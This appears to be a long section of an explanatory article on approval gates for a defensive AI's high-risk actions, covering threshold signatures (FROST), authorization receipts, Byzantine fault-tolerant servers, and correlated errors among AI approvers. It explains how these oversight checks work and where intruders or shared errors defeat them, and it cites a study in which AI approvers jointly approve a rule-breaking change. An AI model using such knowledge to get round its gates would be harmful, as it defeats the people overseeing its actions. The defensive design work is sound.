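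Suppose the secret is 5 and the dealer picks a slope of 3, so the line is *f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x*. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The first approver's share is *f*(1) = 8. The second gets *f*(2) = 11, which leaves 0, and the third gets *f*(3) = 14, which leaves 3.

The first and third approvers can recover the secret from their shares. The line goes from 8 to 3 in two steps, a change of −5, which is 6 modulo 11. The slope is 6 ÷ 2 = 3, so one step back from the first share gives the secret, 8 − 3 = 5. A weighted sum gives the same answer: 7 × 8 + 5 × 3 = 71, which is 5 modulo 11. The weights 7 and 5 depend only on which two approvers take part.

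One share alone reveals nothing about the secret. The first approver knows that the line passes through 8 at *x* = 1, but a secret of 0 would fit with a slope of 8, a secret of 1 with a slope of 7, and so on for all eleven possible secrets. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, each secret remains as likely as before. Real systems replace 11 with a number of about 76 digits. For a 3-of-*n* rule, the dealer adds a random *x*² term, because it takes three points to determine that kind of curve.

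### Why nobody should hold the whole key

Secret sharing protects a key only while it stays in pieces. When two approvers combine their shares, the computer that reconstructs the key holds all of it. Malware on that computer can copy the key and later approve any action without the approvers. If the computer has the same 1% chance of being captured as each approver in the earlier table, the chance of a wrongful action under a 2-of-3 rule rises from 0.03% to about 1%, roughly the same as with a single approver.

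An organisation can reduce this risk by combining the shares on an offline computer and erasing the key afterwards. This suits a recovery key that a company needs once every few years, but a defensive AI may need approval at three in the morning, on a network where an intruder is already active.

The dealer is a similar weakness, because whoever draws the line knows the secret. Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each approver draws their own line and sends every other approver the line's height at that person's position. Each approver then adds the heights they received to the height of their own line at their own position.

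Suppose the three approvers draw the lines 9 + 6*x*, 4 + *x* and 3 + 7*x*. At *x* = 1, these equal 4, 5 and 10 modulo 11, which add up to 19, so the first approver's share is 8. The same sums at *x* = 2 and *x* = 3 give the other two approvers 0 and 3. These are the same shares as before, because the three lines add up to 5 + 3*x* modulo 11, but this time nobody has seen the key, 5.

In real protocols, each approver publishes commitments to their line, which let the others detect a share that doesn't lie on it. Each must also prove that they know their own contribution. Otherwise, the last approver to contribute could choose a value that cancelled out the others' contributions and control the key alone.

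### Signing with the pieces

A threshold signature is a digital signature that *k* of *n* share-holders make jointly without assembling the key. Brandão (2026), in *MPTS 2026 and the NIST Threshold Call*, a talk at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes the number of people needed to sign from the number who can be malicious without making the system insecure. In the usual design, the system stays secure with up to *k* − 1 malicious share-holders.

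FROST, one of the best-known schemes, produces Schnorr signatures, whose arithmetic is easy to split. The small numbers from before can show how. Suppose public values are powers of 2 modulo 23. These powers repeat every eleven steps, so the exponents follow arithmetic modulo 11. The private key 5 then gives the public key 9, because 2⁵ = 32, which is 9 modulo 23. Anyone could work back from 9 to 5, but no ordinary computer can do the same with 76-digit numbers.

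A lone signer picks a random one-time number *r* and publishes *R* = 2ʳ. A hash function, which turns any data into a short digest, converts *R*, the public key and the message into a number *c*. The signer then computes *z* = *r* + *c* × 5, and the signature consists of *R* and *z*. The laptop checks the signature by testing whether 2ᶻ equals *R* × 9ᶜ.

Now let the first and third approvers sign together, with one-time numbers 4 and 9. Multiplying their public values gives *R* = 2⁴ × 2⁹ = 2¹³, which leaves 4. Suppose the hash gives *c* = 2. Each approver multiplies *c* by their weight and their share and adds their one-time number:

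- first approver: 4 + 2 × 7 × 8 = 116, which leaves 6
- third approver: 9 + 2 × 5 × 3 = 39, which leaves 6

The two answers add up to 12, which is 1 modulo 11, so *z* = 1. The laptop compares 2¹ = 2 with 4 × 9² = 324, which is also 2 modulo 23, and accepts the signature. One person holding the whole key could have made the same signature. Brandão notes that signatures from the threshold versions of NIST's standard methods also pass the standard check, so a company can adopt those versions without changing the program on its laptops.

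The simple version above is unsafe when approvers handle several requests at once. An attacker who takes part in many signings at the same time can choose public values so that the honest approvers' answers combine into a signature on something they never approved. FROST prevents this with two rounds:

1. Each approver picks two random one-time numbers, *d* and *e*, and sends the public value of each to a coordinator.
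2. The coordinator sends everyone the message and the full list of public values. Each approver hashes these to get a binding factor *b*, uses *d* + *b* × *e* as their one-time number, and returns an answer as in the example. The coordinator adds up the answers.

An answer made for one request can't be used for another because *b* depends on the message and on who is signing. The coordinator never holds the key or a share of it, so an attacker who captures the coordinator can delay a signature or send approvers a bad request, but can't sign alone.

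Approvers must never reuse a one-time number, because doing so can reveal their share of the key. If the first approver used 4 again with *c* = 3, the answer would be 4 + 3 × 7 × 8 = 172, which leaves a remainder of 7. Subtracting the earlier answer of 6 gives 1, so 7 × the share must leave a remainder of 1, and the only share that fits is 8. An approver's device can reuse a number by accident if someone restores it from a backup, so devices should never back up unused one-time numbers.

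The single signature also doesn't show investigators which approvers took part, so the company needs a separate log of who signed.

### How fast and how secure FROST is

The mathematics adds almost nothing to the time an approval takes. Ed25519, a widely used signature method of the same family, reached 109,000 signatures a second on a four-core processor in its designers' 2011 tests, or one every 37 microseconds on each core. A FROST approver in a small quorum does a few times as much work as an ordinary signer, but this still takes well under a millisecond. Exchanging messages takes much longer. If each round between two offices takes a tenth of a second, signing takes a fifth of a second, and approvers can halve that by doing the first round in advance. An approver who spends five minutes reading the request takes 1,500 times as long as both rounds together.

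An approver who completes the first round and then disappears causes more delay, because the others can't finish that signature and have to start again with another person. A captured approver could do this deliberately. Under a 2-of-3 rule, the coordinator can start signings with all three possible pairs at once, so any two working approvers are enough.

It is harder to prove a threshold scheme such as FROST secure against an adaptive attacker, who watches some signings before deciding whom to capture next, than against one who chooses all victims in advance. NIST's *MPTS 2026*, the programme of a January workshop, summarises a talk in which the cryptographer Elizabeth Crites presented a plausible attack. The attack shows that nobody can prove FROST fully secure against adaptive attackers without changing it or assuming that a particular mathematical problem is hard. Whether that problem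 is hard is an open question.

This matters much less for a small group of approvers. An attacker who captures one approver in a 2-of-3 group has three choices, and one who captures two in a 3-of-5 group has ten. Guessing the choice in advance weakens the proof's security bound by only a factor of three or ten, so an adaptive attacker gains little. The open question is more serious for systems with hundreds of share-holders.

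### The NIST call

NIST is collecting threshold schemes for public study, not running a competition to select a standard. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites teams to submit designs whose outputs can replace those of an ordinary scheme. Each full submission must include a specification, open-source code and performance measurements, which should eventually make it possible to compare signing times.

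Teams first had to preview their plans. NIST lists 26 written previews in the first round, ten in the second and 24 in the third. The FROST team took part in the first round, and the third round's talks ended on 13 October 2026. In January, Brandão gave 19 October as the date for complete submissions, but NIST has since put off confirming the deadlines until after the third round. A company that wants threshold signatures before then has to rely on existing designs and its own reviewers.

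Many of the previews aim to resist quantum computers, because a large enough one could calculate FROST's private key from its public key. At least four teams (Mithril, Quorus, SplitForge and TALUS) propose threshold versions of ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature standard. ML-DSA is harder to split than a Schnorr signature because a signer sometimes has to discard an answer that would leak information about the key and try again, and joint signers must do this without showing each other the discarded answers.

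Approvals expire within minutes, so an attacker who stores them now and breaks the key with the computers of 2040 gains nothing unless laptops still trust that key. The company can therefore start with FROST, as long as it can replace the public key on every machine when it needs to.

### What the approvers should sign

A signature on the word "approved" would fit any request, so the approvers have to sign a full description of the action. Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, proposes a format for this. Software hashes a record of the action, its target and its parameters, and each approver signs that hash together with the rules in force, an expiry time and a random number that nobody uses twice. For a defensive AI, each part prevents a particular misuse:

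- **Exact action.** If the approvers sign "run the clean-up script", somebody can change the script afterwards. They should sign a hash of its contents.
- **Target.** The approval should name the forty machines individually. If it says "the accounts department", an attacker can move a hospital's drug-pump controller into that group before the wipe.
- **Expiry.** An approval given during an attack in March shouldn't still work in September. Schrock's example lasts fifteen minutes.
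- **One-time number.** Without one, an attacker who has copied the approval can send it again once technicians have restored the machines.

To enforce the last rule, a laptop has to keep a record of the numbers it has accepted. Wiping the disk would erase a record stored there, so the record has to be somewhere that survives a wipe, such as a security chip or a separate server. Expiry has a similar weakness, because an intruder who controls a laptop may be able to set its clock back.

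If each signature covers the approval rules, signatures collected under the old rules don't count under new ones. When the company moves from two approvals to three, half-approved requests have to start again. An attacker also can't collect two signatures under a three-person rule and then lower the threshold to two.

*Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) extends the format to several approvers. It is an internet draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and no standards body has endorsed it. Schrock works for EMILIA Protocol, the company developing the format. The September version expires in March 2027.

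EP-QUORUM uses separate keys instead of threshold signatures. Each approver signs the same action on their own device, after unlocking their key with a PIN or biometric check. The system that carries out the action must make the basic checks that any lock should make, and also confirm that one device's key doesn't appear under two names. All signatures must come within a fixed time of the first, fifteen minutes by default, which limits how long an attacker has to capture the last approver once the others have signed.

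Separate signatures show who approved, but the laptops need a list of approvers to check them, which a threshold signature avoids. A company could get both benefits if each approver's device produced its share of the FROST signature and a personal signature for the log in the same step.

Until the current version, EP-QUORUM had an optional feature meant to prove the order in which people signed. It didn't, because someone could prepare all the data in advance and collect the signatures in reverse order. Schrock has replaced the feature but acknowledges that no formal proof covers the new version, and that the three programs that test it share one repository, so their agreement isn't independent evidence. For now, the draft is more useful as a list of cases a gate should reject than as a finished product.

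Schrock suggests that when approvers sign important requests in a fixed order, each should see the earlier decisions, partly because a malicious coordinator might otherwise show them different things. This conflicts with independent judgment because the second approver knows the first one's answer, like the nurses whose checks were primed. The devices could instead compare hashes of what each person saw, which would expose a mismatch without revealing anyone's vote.

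### Replacing lost and stolen shares

When one approver in a 2-of-3 group loses a share, the other two can create a share for a replacement approver without assembling the key, and the public key stays the same. The cryptologists' 3-of-3 rule didn't allow this because it required all three shares.

Stolen shares are more dangerous because a thief can collect them over time. An attacker who copies one approver's share this year and another's in two years has enough to sign. Approvers can prevent this by refreshing their shares. Each approver draws a random line with a height of 0 at *x* = 0 and distributes its heights among all the approvers, as in key generation. Everyone then adds the heights they receive to their old share.

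If these lines add up to 4*x*, the shares 8, 0 and 3 become 1, 8 and 4. They now lie on 5 + 7*x*, so the secret is still 5. A thief who combines the first approver's old share with the third approver's new share gets 7 × 8 + 5 × 4 = 76. The remainder after dividing by 11 is 10, not the secret 5.

Suppose each approver independently has a 10% chance per year that someone copies their share without their noticing. Over five years without refreshing, the chance that an attacker obtains two of the three shares is about 37%. With monthly refreshing, both thefts have to happen in the same month, and the chance falls to about 1.4%. Refreshing doesn't help if the attacker stays on the device and copies each new share. It also fails if old shares survive in backups, because two shares from the same month still reveal the key. Once an attacker may have enough shares to sign, the approvers need a new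 key, and every laptop needs the new public key.

### The internet's root key

The domain name system, which turns names like example.org into numerical addresses, uses digital signatures to help computers detect forged answers. Those signatures lead back to one key for the root zone, the top of the system. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), part of the internet coordinating body ICANN, has managed that key since 2010 in ceremonies streamed online.

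IANA keeps the DNS root zone's key-signing key whole, inside tamper-resistant hardware stored in safes. Its *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "Crypto Officers" to activate the hardware. The officers must come from separate organisations with no affiliation to ICANN, to the ICANN affiliate that runs IANA, or to Verisign, which maintains the root zone. An earlier US government proposal, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, would have split the key itself among several operators. The current arrangement prevents an outsider from signing alone, but it depends more on the hardware and the building than splitting the key would.

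A faulty safe delayed a root key ceremony in California in February 2020. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) announced that staff had found a fault in the safe's security mechanism the day before the ceremony. According to The Register (2020), a locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock. Davies (2020), in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, mentioned a complete replica facility in Virginia as a possible alternative, but the team opened the safe and held the ceremony in California a few days late. The delay didn't interrupt the service because the signatures from the previous ceremony were still valid.

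Two months later, the problem was getting the officers to the ceremony. The pandemic affected all of them at once, and the 41st ceremony had to go ahead without them. If each of seven officers had an independent 10% chance of being absent, fewer than three would turn up about once in 5,700 ceremonies. *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says* (Murphy, 2020) reported that ICANN's board had warned of that risk if too few people could meet. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) describes how four outside representatives sent in their safe-deposit keys so that staff could stand in for them. The Register adds that the ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three, in case nobody could meet again soon.

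These choices were reasonable, but for one day the organisation's own staff held keys that outsiders normally hold as a check on it. A company should decide before an emergency who may stand in for an approver, preferably someone from the same outside group.

Changing the root key takes years because software all over the world must first add the new one to its trusted keys. ICANN delayed the first change from 2017 to 2018 after data suggested that some systems weren't ready. For the second change, IANA generated a key in 2023 but abandoned it because the hardware holding it was no longer supported, according to CircleID's *The 2024 2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover Updates and Observations* (2026). IANA generated a replacement in April 2024, published it in January 2025 and began signing with it on 11 October 2026, according to its *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*. IANA plans to revoke the old key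 in January 2027 and remove it that March.

ICANN announced on 15 October that the change had gone as planned, though it was looking into reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. Many systems automatically start to trust a new root key thirty days after they first see it published with the old key's signature. A company could update its laptops in the same way, and the waiting period would give staff time to notice a key an attacker had introduced. A laptop switched off throughout the changeover would still need a technician to update it.

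IANA (2026) reports sixteen consecutive audits of the root key without an exception. That is a better record than the missile force's or the NSA's, probably in part because the key ceremonies are public, scripted and held only quarterly. Nobody can assemble officers from several organisations in time to stop ransomware, so these ceremonies suit rarer decisions, such as creating the approvers' key or replacing it after a theft.

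### What a valid signature proves

A valid threshold signature proves that somebody used at least *k* shares of the key, but not that *k* people approved. Schrock says that rebuilding a key from shares "proves only that enough shares were combined". One person may hold two devices, or two approvers may have given an assistant their PINs. An intruder who takes over a Windows domain that holds all the shares can sign anything alone.

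If every approver's device runs the same signing software, one malicious update can compromise them all at once. Approvers can reduce this risk by using different programs that follow the same FROST specification, or at least by installing updates on different days.

The signatures are just as valid when the approvers are careless or deceived by a false display. Schrock recommends recording when each approver first saw a request and when they signed it, since an approval after two seconds is good evidence that the approver didn't read it. Those times come from the approval system, so whoever runs that system could alter them. A company could also reject any approval that arrives within thirty seconds, but an approver who knows the rule can wait that long without reading the request.

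## Running the gate on several computers

A signature protects nothing unless a program checks it, and whoever controls that program can skip the check. When each laptop checks the approvers' signature itself, an intruder has to defeat the laptops one at a time. Other tasks, such as disabling accounts, sending commands to a third party's machine or enforcing a limit of 20 quarantines an hour, go through a central server. An intruder who captures that server can act without any approvals, add an accomplice to the approver list or erase the record of approvals already used. The whole gate is then only as hard to capture as one machine, as it is when one computer reassembles a split key. If the server crashes, it also blocks every action that depends on it.

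The remedy is to run the gate on several computers. The number needed depends on whether they only vote or must also store the same information.

### Voting to one simple device

Suppose a single trustworthy device counts votes from *n* computers, of which *f* may be captured. As with human approvers, the threshold *k* must be at least *f* + 1 and at most *n* − *f*, so *n* must be at least 2*f* + 1.

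Power engineers have built a gate like this for substations. Protective relays watch the current and trip a circuit breaker when a fault threatens equipment such as a transformer, which can cost millions of dollars and take over a year to replace. Operators often install several relays and let any of them trip the breaker alone, so one captured relay can cut off many customers. In *Real-Time Byzantine Resilience for Power Grid Substations* (2022), Bommareddy, Qian and colleagues made the breaker act only when *f* + 1 relays issue the same command at about the same time, so that *f* captured relays cannot trip it. Three relays would be enough to withstand one capture, but the system uses four because it takes each out of service in turn to remove any undetected intruder. The exchange must finish within 4.167 milliseconds, a quarter of a cycle of American mains power, and it did so on their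 testbed. *ByzSec* (2024), a later version by Bonebrake, Sebastian Cardenas and colleagues, drew on advice from three hardware vendors and met the timing rules for a 345-kilovolt protection scheme.

This small number of relays is enough because the breaker's state depends only on the latest command, and tripping it twice has the same effect as tripping it once. Quarantining a laptop works the same way, so three voting computers could guard that action.

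### When the computers have to remember the same things

An approval is different because it should work only once. Suppose servers A, B and C each keep their own records, any two can authorise an action, and an intruder has captured C. The AI uses a genuine approval to shut down a hospital's network, and A and C vote for it. Staff bring the network back a few minutes later. The intruder then submits the same approval, which hasn't expired, to B and C. B has no record of it, so it votes yes along with C, and the network goes down again.

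To prevent this, any two groups that can make a decision must have an honest server in common. This is called quorum overlap. If each decision needs *q* votes out of *n*, two groups of *q* servers share at least 2*q* − *n* members. Up to *f* of the shared members may be captured, so

2*q* − *n* ≥ *f* + 1

The gate also has to work when *f* servers don't respond, so *q* can be at most *n* − *f*. Substituting *q* = *n* − *f* into the inequality gives *n* − 2*f* ≥ *f* + 1, so *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

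With four servers, one of them captured, each decision needs three votes. Any two groups of three share at least two servers, so at least one shared server is honest and refuses an approval that has already been used. Three servers are not enough. If each decision needs two votes, the only shared server may be the captured one, and if it needs all three, the captured server can block every decision.

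A fifth server doesn't help by itself, because two groups of three out of five may share only one member, so each decision would need four votes. Extra servers are useful because they can stand in for one that is out of service for cleaning. Bommareddy and colleagues give the server totals for that case, and the table assumes one server is out at a time.

| Captures withstood | Voting to a trusted device | The same, with one out for cleaning | Sharing a memory | The same, with one out for cleaning |
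|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

Overlap protects one-time approvals, but it isn't enough to enforce a running total. Suppose each of the four servers votes for at most 20 quarantines an hour. The three honest servers can cast 60 votes in total, and each quarantine needs only two of them plus the captured server's vote. By sending different requests to different pairs, the intruder can get 30 quarantines through. The servers can enforce the limit only if they all process the same requests in the same order.

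### The Byzantine generals

Agreeing on an order is hard because a captured server can send different messages to different servers. When a server can misbehave in any way, computer scientists call the failure a Byzantine fault. The name comes from a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), in which a commanding general sends his lieutenants an order, "attack" or "retreat", by messenger. All loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow his order.

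With three generals, one traitor is enough to defeat any method. Suppose the first lieutenant receives the order "attack", but the second tells him that the order was "retreat". The first lieutenant can't tell whether the second is lying or the commander sent two different orders. Because the commander may be loyal, the first lieutenant has to obey the order he received. The second lieutenant has to reason in the same way, so a traitorous commander can make one attack and the other retreat. Lamport and his co-authors warn readers to be very suspicious of informal arguments like this one, although this result is correct. Their earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, had overturned a general assumption that three processors could tolerate one faulty one.

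A fourth general solves the problem, because the three lieutenants can tell each other what orders they received and follow the majority. If the commander is loyal and orders an attack, a traitorous lieutenant can claim the order was "retreat", but each loyal lieutenant still counts two attacks to one retreat. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and pass on his orders truthfully, so they end up with the same three reports and make the same choice, even if his orders conflict.

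Unforgeable signatures weaken the traitor, because two contradictory signed orders prove that the commander lied. According to Pease and colleagues, 2*f* + 1 processors are then enough. But that requires the generals to detect missing messages, and on a network under attack they can't tell a missing message from a slow one. An intruder can often slow an honest server more easily than take it over. A gate that runs over the internet should therefore have 3*f* + 1 servers even if every message is signed.

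Special hardware can also cut the required number of computers to 2*f* + 1. In *Pangolin* (Franke-Bergmann, Leinweber and colleagues, 2026), a protected area of each computer's processor will not sign two different messages for the same round. The design depends on nobody breaking the protected area. For a company that needs only one gate, avoiding that dependence is probably worth the cost of a fourth server.

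### Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

The best-known protocol for keeping servers in the same order comes from Castro and Liskov (1999), in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*. One server, the primary, proposes the order and the others, the backups, check it. Suppose four servers run a gate, one may be captured, and the defensive AI asks to wipe forty machines:

1. **Request.** The AI sends the primary the signed request with its approvals.
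2. **Pre-prepare.** The primary gives the request the next number in the sequence, say 57, and sends the number and a hash of the request to the backups. A backup accepts only if the signatures are valid and it hasn't already accepted a different request as number 57 from this primary.
3. **Prepare.** Each backup that accepts tells all the other servers. A server moves on once it has the primary's message and matching messages from two backups. Three servers now support this request as number 57, so by quorum overlap no other request can get that number from this primary.
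4. **Commit.** Each server that has reached this point tells the others. Once a server has three commit messages, counting its own, and has finished every earlier request, it carries out number 57. It checks the approvals, marks them as used and issues the wipe command.
5. **Reply.** Each server sends its result, and the recipient accepts a result when two servers agree on it, since at least one of them must be honest.

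The commit step keeps number 57 assigned to the wipe if the primary changes. Without it, one server might carry out the wipe just before the primary failed, and the next primary, unaware of this, might give number 57 to something else. Three commit messages mean that at least two honest servers hold proof that number 57 was the wipe. Installing a new primary takes three servers, so at least one of those two will be among them and will pass the proof on.

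A captured primary can ignore a request. The AI then sends it to all the servers, and each backup starts a timer. If the timers run out, the backups move to the next primary in a fixed rotation and allow twice as long if that one fails too. One captured backup can't force a change of primary. The designer has to choose the length of the first timer, which is roughly how long a captured primary can delay an urgent shutdown.

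The servers must also reach the same result from the same input. An expiry time can break this rule, because a server whose clock is two seconds fast may reject an approval that the others accept. In Castro and Liskov's solution, the primary proposes a value, such as the current time, and the backups reject it if it is clearly wrong. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so it shouldn't be part of the servers' check. It can still be an approver that signs its answer once.

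### How long agreement takes

When the computers are all at one site, the delay is tiny. Castro and Liskov measured 3.35 milliseconds for an empty request to four workstations on a 1990s office network, compared with 0.82 milliseconds for one server without the protocol. *uBFT* (2022) aims for microsecond delays.

When servers are on different continents, most of the delay comes from messages travelling between them. In *Exploring Adaptive Byzantine Quorum Systems to Improve Latency in the WAN*, Gnan, Kapitza and Berger (2026) simulated 16 servers across all continents using a year of recorded network delays between Amazon's data centres. With the usual voting rule and up to three captured servers, the primary reached agreement in 232 milliseconds. In their main comparison, senders waited an average of 286 to 486 milliseconds, depending on the voting rule and the number of captures the system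 could withstand. After the primary crashed, average waits by region ranged from 451 to 670 milliseconds until the system had adjusted.

Other recent studies report similar delays. Franke-Bergmann and colleagues report average agreement times of 249 milliseconds for 10 computers and 321 for 50, on machines set up to imitate 13 Amazon regions. When a third of the 50 had crashed, the slowest 5% of requests took more than 1.2 seconds. *Hydrozoan* (2026) reports a median delay of 743 milliseconds on a real Amazon network with 14 machines down, and finds that the delay depends mainly on how far apart the voting machines are.

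The slowest of Gnan and colleagues' main average waits was about half a second. An approver who needs five minutes to read a request takes about 600 times as long. Even when the AI acts alone, a half-second wait adds only about $8 of damage at $1,000 a minute. Gnan and colleagues cut the average wait by 34% by letting as few as five well-connected servers out of 16 decide, but the system could then withstand the capture of only two servers, compared with five under the usual rule. There is little reason to accept that trade in a quorum gate, because the wait is already so short.

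Since distance adds so little delay, the four servers can sit in different places, where one fire or one intruder in a server room can't affect them all. But if only one server is inside the hospital when the AI cuts it off from the internet, the hospital loses the gate just when it may want to shut down more systems. Putting three inside would keep the gate working, but an intruder who took over that room would control it. A separate mobile or satellite link that carries only the gate's messages would let the hospital use the gate without keeping three servers inside, as long as the link works.

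### Replacing the last counter with a signature

Something still has to count the two matching replies before the wipe happens, and an intruder could attack it. Bommareddy and colleagues faced this problem with a circuit breaker. In their first design, a controller attached to the breaker counted the relays' messages. In the second, the relays make a threshold signature together, and the controller checks only that signature and its time stamp. The second design is somewhat slower, but it leaves much less code in the controller for an intruder to attack.

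All the relays had to sign exactly the same message, including its timestamp, and there was no time for another round of messages to agree on one. Each relay therefore rounds its clock to the millisecond and signs two versions, one for the current millisecond and one for the next. Servers that have just run Castro and Liskov's protocol have already agreed on every detail of the command, so they can sign it immediately.

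In the wipe example, each of the four servers would hold a share of a key, and any two shares would be enough to sign. An honest server signs only after the commit step, so a valid signature shows that at least one honest server committed the request. The laptops should require this signature as well as the approvers' signatures. An intruder who captured two servers could then bypass the hourly limits but couldn't forge an approval.

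Franke-Bergmann and colleagues use a similar signature so that whoever sends a request needs a reply from only one computer. The signature added about 45 milliseconds to the median wait. Splitting the key is safer for a gate, because their version keeps the whole signing key in every computer's protected area, and an attacker who broke into one of those areas would get the key.

The target remains a single component. Anyone who controls the network gateway can send commands through it to a third party's server without a signature. A company could put two gateways of different makes in a row, each checking the signature, but a fault in either would block the action.

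### Agreeing on the wrong action

If no more than *f* servers are captured, the protocol guarantees that the honest ones carry out the same requests in the same order, even if the AI sending the requests is captured. It doesn't guarantee that the requests are right. Lamport and his co-authors wanted to stop a small number of traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they didn't try to define a bad plan. They used a majority vote instead, reasoning that a few traitors can sway the result only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split.

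*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes how a gate can fail even when no participant has been compromised. Several AI systems examine a request to give an account write access to a company's live systems. Each one follows the protocol, signs correctly and answers in time, but together they approve a change that breaks the company's own rule for keeping those systems separate. Adding servers can't solve this problem, because they would accurately record the decision even if the approvers judged badly.

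The protocol doesn't keep requests confidential either. Each server reads every request, so a captured server can leak the AI's plans, just as a captured approver can.

### One flaw in every server

The bound of 3*f* + 1 is useful only if capturing one server doesn't make it easy to capture the next. If all four servers run the same software, a flaw in it lets one attack capture them all. Johns Hopkins University's *Real-Time Byzantine Resilient Systems*, which describes the project behind the substation relays, gives this as the reason such systems need different software on different machines.

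No single flaw must affect more than *f* servers, so a group of 3*f* + 1 servers needs at least four different versions of the software, however large the group. Two operating systems split evenly across four servers aren't enough, because a flaw in either would expose two machines and the gate can withstand the capture of only one.

Castro and Liskov also recommend a different administrator and a different root password for each server. Their own system kept working despite a bug they found while running it, because the bug struck the servers independently. They acknowledge that the protocol can't hide an error that occurs on every server. Running different software on each server is only a partial remedy. He and Yu cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs failed together.

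Rebuilding every server each week limits the time an intruder has to capture a second one, much as refreshing key shares limits the time a thief has to steal enough of them. It doesn't help if the rebuilt servers have the same flaw and the intruder already knows how to exploit it. The rebuilding tool needs protection too, because anyone who controls an account that can reinstall all four servers can capture all four. Running four different operating systems also helps little if all the servers are in one cloud account that a single administrator can open.

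## Using AI systems as approvers

AI approvers answer in seconds. When an intruder was doing $1,000 of damage a minute, waiting ten minutes for a person cost more than the approval saved. In *Specifying AI-SDLC Processes*, Prifti, De Meo and Provetti (2026) take three seconds as a typical time for one call to a language model, and measured only 33 milliseconds of extra delay from the gate around it. In the intruder example, a three-second wait would cost about $45 on average, so asking would be worthwhile even if the approver caught only one mistake in a hundred. An approver that spent a minute pulling login records first would have to catch 18% of mistakes to be worthwhile.

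A panel of AI systems could therefore replace people wherever people are too slow, provided that its members don't all make the same mistakes.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Engineers faced the same problem with ordinary software. Some proposed having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote, on the assumption that separate teams make separate mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in the 1980s in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson gave them all the same specification and told them not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs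 and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. One program from Virginia failed on 2,297 inputs and one from California on 936. They failed together on 325 inputs, compared with about two expected if their failures were independent.

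About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds the numbers. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others, and the shared faults appeared at both universities. Some parts of a problem are probably harder, and people make the same mistakes on them wherever they studied.

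Knight and Leveson warned that they had tested only one small program. They thought voting could still help, but less than it would if failures were independent. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

### How often language models err together

Language models can be expected to share mistakes more than students do, because their training data overlaps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second, whereas random choice would give 13% and 33%. Coming from the same company raised this agreement by only about seven percentage points on the first set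 and two on the second, so using models from different companies helps a little. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even across companies.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

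Some of this agreement comes from flawed test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models it tested missed, and traced some of the shared "errors" to flaws in the questions.

Approvers mostly answer yes or no, so two that misjudge the same request always agree. How often they are wrong at the same time is therefore a more useful measure than how often they agree. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this with nine models from seven families, which had to decide how one sentence relates to another. The answer most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct. Each model was wrong on about a third of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong together on fewer than one item, but this happened on 51. When all nine gave the same answer, it was correct only 90.9% of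 the time. The majority vote scored 72.0% and the best single model 71.8%, while Kohli's simulation of independent voters scored about 94%.

Kohli converts this into an effective number of votes. If *k* judges make errors with an average correlation *φ*, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, then

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

The measured correlation was 0.39, so nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Five judges are worth 1.95, and adding more can never raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling for any panel whose members' errors stay positively correlated. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one.

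These were puzzles about sentences, and a third were chosen because people disagreed about them. The models are older than those a company would use in late 2026. The 0.39 is therefore a poor estimate for requests to wipe machines, but it is a reason to doubt any panel designed on the assumption that the figure is zero.

Prifti and colleagues give a formula for what correlation does to a gate. If each of *k* approvers misses a bad request with probability *p*, and all must approve, the chance that the request gets through is

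*p*ᵏ + *φ* × (*p* − *p*ᵏ)

With three approvers who each miss 20% of bad requests, 0.8% get through if their errors are independent and 20% if they are identical. With Kohli's correlation, 8.3% get through, and adding two more approvers lowers that only to 7.8%. A common cause similarly limited how far adding people to a panel could reduce errors. The formula overestimates the risk for large panels because it treats the approvers as either fully independent or perfect copies of each other. For Kohli's nine judges, it predicts that all are wrong on about 13% of items, but he found 5%.

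### An honest quorum for a wrong action

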